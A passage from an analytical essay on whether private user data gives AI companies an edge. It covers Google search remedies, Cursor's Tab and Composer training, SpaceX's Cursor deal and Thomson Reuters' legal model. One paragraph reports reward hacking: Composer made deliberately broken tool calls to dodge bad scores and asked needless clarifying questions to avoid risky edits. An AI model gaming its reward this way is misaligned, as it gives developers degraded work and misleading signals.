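Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9. They still disagree about how to carry out the original order. Google has told the trial court that the government wants measures that go beyond that order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

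Some critics consider the order far too weak. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that the judges in the search and advertising technology cases found that Google broke the law but let it keep its main competitive advantages. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

The experiments partly support this complaint. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine, and Allcott and colleagues found that defaults affect Bing's share far more than data does. But they also found that simply making Bing the default would hurt the many people who strongly prefer Google. In their simulations, a better approach was to give people a few weeks with Bing and then make them choose, which would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points with almost no harm to users.

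Data sharing is easier to justify as a way to help companies much smaller than Bing. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest search engines to give rivals access to data on queries, clicks and rankings. Klein and colleagues support that rule because of their results for rare searches. Lei and colleagues are more cautious, because the company they studied improved its own suggestions faster when it could no longer rely on the leader's. A rival that receives ready-made suggestions may not collect the data it needs to produce its own.

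### From search engines to AI applications

The search engines in these studies learned mainly from clicks on the same or similar queries. Many searches that were rare for Cliqz were probably unusual wordings of common questions, which a foundation model can often handle without user data. Pretraining helps less with rare facts. For most AI applications, private data therefore likely matters in well under 74% of cases, but the share won't be zero.

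An AI application may also learn more slowly than a search engine. Millions of people click on search results every day, while a claims sorter that handles 10,000 claims a year can collect at most that many adjusters' decisions. A newcomer could take much longer than 16 weeks to make up half of its disadvantage.

If returns are logarithmic, though, a newcomer can get close to the leader's accuracy with much less data. Suppose each doubling of the data raises a claims sorter's accuracy by half a percentage point. A company with 200,000 claims would be about 3.3 points ahead of a newcomer with 2,000. The newcomer would close half of that gap by reaching 20,000 claims, a tenth of the leader's total.

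The finding on customer response is the hardest to apply to AI applications. People who search the web pay nothing, rarely compare search engines, and lose little when a result is poor. An insurer pays for its software, can test two products on the same closed claims, and can work out what each extra mistake costs. It would probably respond more strongly to a gain in accuracy than Google users did to a change in Bing's results. But employees who use whichever AI assistant came with their office software are in much the same position as people who use the search engine that came with their browser, so for that kind of product, being the default may be worth more than having the most data.

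The autocomplete experiment comes closest to a test of a current AI product, since Lei and colleagues describe search suggestions as an early use of generative AI. A more direct test would give randomly chosen customers a model trained on more user data and track its accuracy and how many of them renew. The coding company Cursor has run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly chosen users. A business that sells to 50 insurers would struggle to do the same, because with 25 customers in each group, even renewal rates of 80% and 92% could easily differ by chance.

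## Companies that train on their own archives and users

Anysphere, the San Francisco startup that makes the AI code editor Cursor, trains models on usage data, such as which suggestions programmers accept. Cursor has enough users for Anysphere to run experiments that a supplier to 50 insurers can't. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, trained its models using its archive and its own experts, not customer data.

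### Cursor's autocomplete

Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit every time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, its prediction appears on screen, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

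Wrong suggestions are distracting, and the programmer's next step is sometimes impossible to predict, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022 a competing tool, GitHub Copilot, reportedly used a small separate model for this. That model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

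Cursor trained the autocomplete model itself, using a form of reinforcement fine-tuning in which users' reactions take the place of a grader. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with a chance above 25%, even though it is never given the probabilities. For a threshold of 50%, the rewards would be 0.5 and −0.5. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to edits elsewhere in the code.

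The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487. The model therefore became much less annoying, but not noticeably better at guessing what programmers wanted. Fewer unwanted suggestions may still be worth a lot to someone who sees hundreds of suggestions a day.

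### The coding agent's five-hour loop

Cursor also has its own model for longer work, Composer, which reads files, edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it learns from users:

1. Cursor gives users the current version and collects billions of tokens of their interactions with it.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
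3. The training algorithm adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The company used an A/B test to measure the improvement in an early version, Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
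|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are small gains for billions of tokens per cycle. If the change is relative and users had kept 80% of the edits before, they would keep about 81.8% afterwards. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how many cycles the test covered, so it isn't clear how quickly the gains add up. None of the three measures shows whether customers stayed with Cursor or paid more for it.

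Cursor trains on real users because it can't simulate them accurately. A simulation can copy the agent's computer fairly well, but not the person who gives the instructions, gets impatient and changes their mind.

Training on users' reactions can also reward the wrong behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid a bad score by making a broken call on tasks where it would probably fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and changed the rewards. A claims sorter rewarded whenever an adjuster accepted its rating might similarly learn to propose the rating a tired adjuster is least likely to change.

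Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would add within-user learning.

### Why old reactions lose their value

Tab's training method is called a policy gradient. It works out how to change the weights from

gradient of average reward = average of *R* · ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*)

Here *s* is the situation, such as the code on the screen, *a* is what the model did, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave that action, and *R* is the reward. ∇ ln π is the direction to move the weights to make *a* more likely. The weights move in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

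The average has to cover the current model's behavior, but after each update the existing records describe the previous model's. Suppose the old model made suggestion A 90% of the time and suggestion B 10% of the time, while the new one makes them 40% and 60% of the time. A developer could correct for this by counting each old record of B six times and each old record of A as less than half a record. But the estimate would then depend mostly on the few records of B, and 1,000 old records would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 265 new records.

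The problem is much worse for long answers, because small changes in the probability of each token multiply. If a new version is 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, it is about 21,000 times more likely to write the whole answer. Cursor avoids most of this problem by collecting fresh data for each update. For Tab, releasing a version and gathering the next batch takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which users make up to 33 million requests.

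A claims sorter that handles 10,000 claims a year would receive about six in five hours, so it couldn't learn this way. However, when an adjuster changes "moderate" to "major", the correction is a labelled example that any later model can train on for as long as the insurer's rules stay the same. Acceptances and rejections lose value as the model changes, because they are reactions to that model's suggestions.

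For a company like Cursor, this makes a steady supply of users more important than a large store of past user reactions. A newcomer with few users would have trouble starting, because each update needs a large batch of reactions to produce a usable signal.

### What Composer learned before it had users

Most of Composer's ability came from its base model and from training separate from the five-hour loop. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued pretraining it on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement fine-tuning on simulated tasks.

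The table compares the models on two tests. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, often described very briefly. SWE-bench Multilingual is a public test of bug fixing.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual, run by Cursor | SWE-bench Multilingual, reported by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
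| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | – |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model on CursorBench. On the public test, it scored almost nine points higher when both models ran in Cursor's software, but less than one point higher than the score Moonshot had reported for Kimi. The training seems to have mostly taught the model to work inside Cursor and to handle the vague requests that real programmers make, which is useful to Cursor's customers but isn't a general advance in fixing bugs.

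Continued pretraining did contribute. In an experiment on a smaller Qwen model, Cursor continued pretraining with three amounts of compute, then applied the same reinforcement fine-tuning to each version. The versions with lower loss after continued pretraining had higher rewards after fine-tuning.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, gives two reasons for training in simulation before learning from users. People won't use a bad model, so they won't give it feedback. In simulation, the model can also attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, which makes it easier to tell good attempts from bad ones, whereas a user normally provides only one attempt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that helped run the training, calls learning from users the "cherry on top", though Cassano hopes it will eventually become a much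 bigger part of training.

Much of the material for the simulations is public. Cassano says that Cursor doesn't buy environments from outside suppliers because GitHub already has a huge number of working software projects. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for this model, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, Composer has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. A competitor could create the same kind of task without any users.

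Usage data probably played some part even before the five-hour loop. Cursor designed its simulated tasks to match the most common uses of the product, which it knows from its users. When the interviewer suggested that Cursor's position gave it unusual access to data for continued pretraining, Cassano agreed. Cursor hasn't disclosed what that data contained, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 25-point gain depended on it.

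### Composer and newer general models

Cursor's Composer 2.5 came close to the best general models of its time and was much cheaper to run. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Composer scored 63 on an independent index of coding tasks, compared with 65 for GPT-5.5 and 67 for Claude Opus 4.7. Each model ran in its own company's software, with the two general models at high effort settings. A task cost $0.44 with Composer and $4.14 with Claude. When the general models ran in Cursor's software instead, Composer scored higher than both.

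The lead on Cursor's own test has changed hands as new models have come out.

| Date | Cursor's model | Best general model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Composer 2: 61.3% | GPT-5.4: 63.9% |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5: 63.2% | Claude Opus 4.7: 64.8% |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6: 70.8% | Claude Fable 5: 70.5% |
| Later in 2026 | Grok 4.7: 46.3% | Claude Fable 5.1: 51.8% |

Scores from different rows aren't comparable because Cursor keeps making the test harder. The August figures come from a post that Elon Musk shared, which 24/7 Wall St. relayed in *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). The last row comes from Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7*.

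Cursor trained the two Grok models jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX. Cursor describes their predecessor, Grok 4.5, as its first model built for much more than software engineering. So a company that had specialized in software engineering started building general models within a few months of releasing Composer 2.5.

Cursor wrote the test, holds an enormous amount of usage data, and trains its models for this kind of work, yet general models led in three of the four comparisons. If the data gives Cursor an advantage, it shows up more clearly in cost. Grok 4.6 scored only 0.3 points higher than Fable 5, but it cost $2.81 per task, while Fable 5 cost $17.32. Some of that difference may come from model size and profit margins rather than data.

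### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it. It chose to buy, and the deal closed on August 14, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor included a popular product, its engineers and its customers, so the price doesn't measure the value of Cursor's data alone. SpaceX's own AI business had few business users, and WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) suggests that part of the attraction was what SpaceX called Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers". Cursor got access to SpaceX's very large supply of chips.

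SpaceX trained Grok 4.5, released in July, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data that recorded how developers worked with agents (Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.5*). Records that are too old for the five-hour loop can therefore still be useful as training text. It is hard to tell how much they helped Grok 4.5, because the training data also accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor disclosed this on the results page for a later version of the test.

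The deal also shows that competitors can get around a company's exclusive access to its usage data by partnering with the company or buying it, though very few could pay $60 billion.

Cursor still depended on outside model suppliers despite having so much data. Two weeks after SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop providing models to Cursor on November 12 and would not give it new ones in the meantime. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It later extended the deadline without announcing a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Cursor, renamed Grok Build in December, still offers models from Anthropic and Google, which suggests that its own models don't meet every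 customer's needs.

### Thomson Reuters' archive

In August 2026 Thomson Reuters launched a language model called Thomson. It trained the model on material from Westlaw, its legal guidance service Practical Law, its tax service Checkpoint, and Reuters news. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the training mixture contained 200 billion tokens. An insurer with 200,000 claim files of 2,000 tokens each would have 400 million tokens, one five-hundredth as many.

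The final training run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million the company spent over two years. Most of the effort went into people and earlier work. The core team had around 30 scientists and engineers and could draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts.

Thomson Reuters had first tried easier methods, including LoRA fine-tuning, which improved the targeted tasks but made the model worse at others, much as in the experiments on forgetting. It then built a process it could repeat with each better open model. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that the company had changed the starting model close to half a dozen times, most recently to Qwen 3.5. Each time, it reused the archive and the experts' work but had to retrain the weights.

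The experts supplied old documents and also helped define what counts as a good answer. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes senior lawyers spending months writing marking criteria for difficult research questions. An answer might look convincing with only nine of the 15 elements it needs. Other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between answers with a particular client's position in mind. For example, a model trained only on legal texts may flag an indemnity clause both in a commercial contract, where it is usually important, and in a confidentiality agreement, where it rarely matters.

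Kardos-Nyheim argues that a law firm's advantage lies more in its lawyers' judgement, which they almost never write down, than in its past documents, because such documents circulate and deals become public. This is a surprising argument from a company with 175 years of edited content. Lawyers' judgement is in one respect easier to copy than that archive, because a competitor can hire experienced lawyers too.

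Thomson Reuters' best-known result is a factuality score of 0.83, meaning 83% of the claims in its research answers had citations that supported them. Two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68. But Thomson Reuters' model had access to Westlaw and Practical Law, while the others had only the open web, and better sources alone could explain much of the gap.

LawNext describes a fairer comparison, in which Thomson, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were each tested twice. Thomson was competitive but didn't lead when the models had only the web, and it beat both others when all three could use Thomson Reuters' content. If training on the archive had mainly taught Thomson more law, that training should have helped in the web-only test too. The results fit better with an explanation from Andrew Bean, who leads Thomson Reuters' evaluations, that the model benefited from practising with its own research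 tools.

Thomson Reuters (2026) argues in its launch statement that training and expert work produce gains that access to content does not. The second comparison supports this, but the company's own experts wrote the questions and marking criteria, and may have rewarded the style of answer their colleagues had trained the model to give. A more informative test would compare the model with a copy of its base model that had the same research tools and practice but had never trained on the archive.

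The company has used less than 10% of its content for training so far. Kardos-Nyheim says the model is weaker in areas where the company hasn't yet used the relevant content, which implies more of the archive will help, though the launch statement says the next step is "not simply feeding it more data".

Thomson handles only 5% to 10% of the work in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' assistant for lawyers, mostly reviewing large numbers of documents. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with some smaller ones, do the rest. Joel Hron, the chief technology officer, expects Thomson's share to grow. For now, the archive probably protects Thomson Reuters more through retrieval than through training. Any good model can search Westlaw if Thomson Reuters allows it, but a competitor without Westlaw has no equivalent archive for its model to search.

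### C3 AI's private programming system

C3 AI, a business software company, needed a model that could write code for its own programming framework. The framework's central part, the Type System, doesn't appear in public training data. According to Lorica, general models that could only look up the documentation passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. With agents and tools, they passed about 60%, but each response took around two minutes.

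Pretraining clearly didn't cover this task. Looking up the rules wasn't enough, perhaps because writing a working program means applying many unfamiliar rules at once. Yet agents and tools closed much of the gap without private training, and a faster general model might make the two-minute wait less important. C3 AI now fine-tunes its own model, Narwhal, for documentation, customer support and coding in the framework. It has done this over five generations as better open models have appeared.

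C3 AI's data is strictly exclusive because the company wrote the framework, but the data is useful only to people who use C3 AI's software. A competitor with a different framework does not need it and can train on its own data. A good coding assistant might persuade existing customers to stay, but it gives C3 AI no advantage with a company that is still choosing between frameworks.

Reddit's case is closer to training on ordinary user data. It used Amazon's Nova Forge to build a moderation model that accounts for how its communities behave. Lorica reports that Reddit then missed fewer threats and replaced several older models with one. Better moderation may make the site more pleasant, but people probably choose Reddit mostly for the other people on it, which is an ordinary network effect.

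### The limits of company cases

Companies choose which results to publish, and one that trains on its users' data and gains nothing has little reason to announce it. Chance can also mislead an honest company. If it tries 20 useless changes and accepts any result that would occur by luck only 5% of the time, it should expect one apparent success. A reader who sees only that success can't tell it from a real one.

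These companies also have no rival that differs from them only in its data. Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious comparison for Cursor, but both have popular coding tools of their own and far larger training budgets. Claude outperforming Composer therefore wouldn't prove that Cursor's data is useless, and a cost advantage for Composer could have causes other than the data.

Companies usually improve several things at once. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists a longer training run, text written by other models, better engineering data, an improved training method and a wide range of new simulated tasks, and nobody could tell from the final score how much each contributed. A growing company also earns more money, hires better engineers and becomes better known, so its data and success would rise together even if the data didn't help.

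Cursor has enough users to separate these effects with a randomised test. It could compare otherwise identical models trained on feedback from 1%, 10% and 100% of its users, then repeat the test with a newer base model to see how much of the benefit remained. If Cursor published the results, a competitor could use them to estimate how many users it would need to come close to Cursor, which may be one reason not to publish them.
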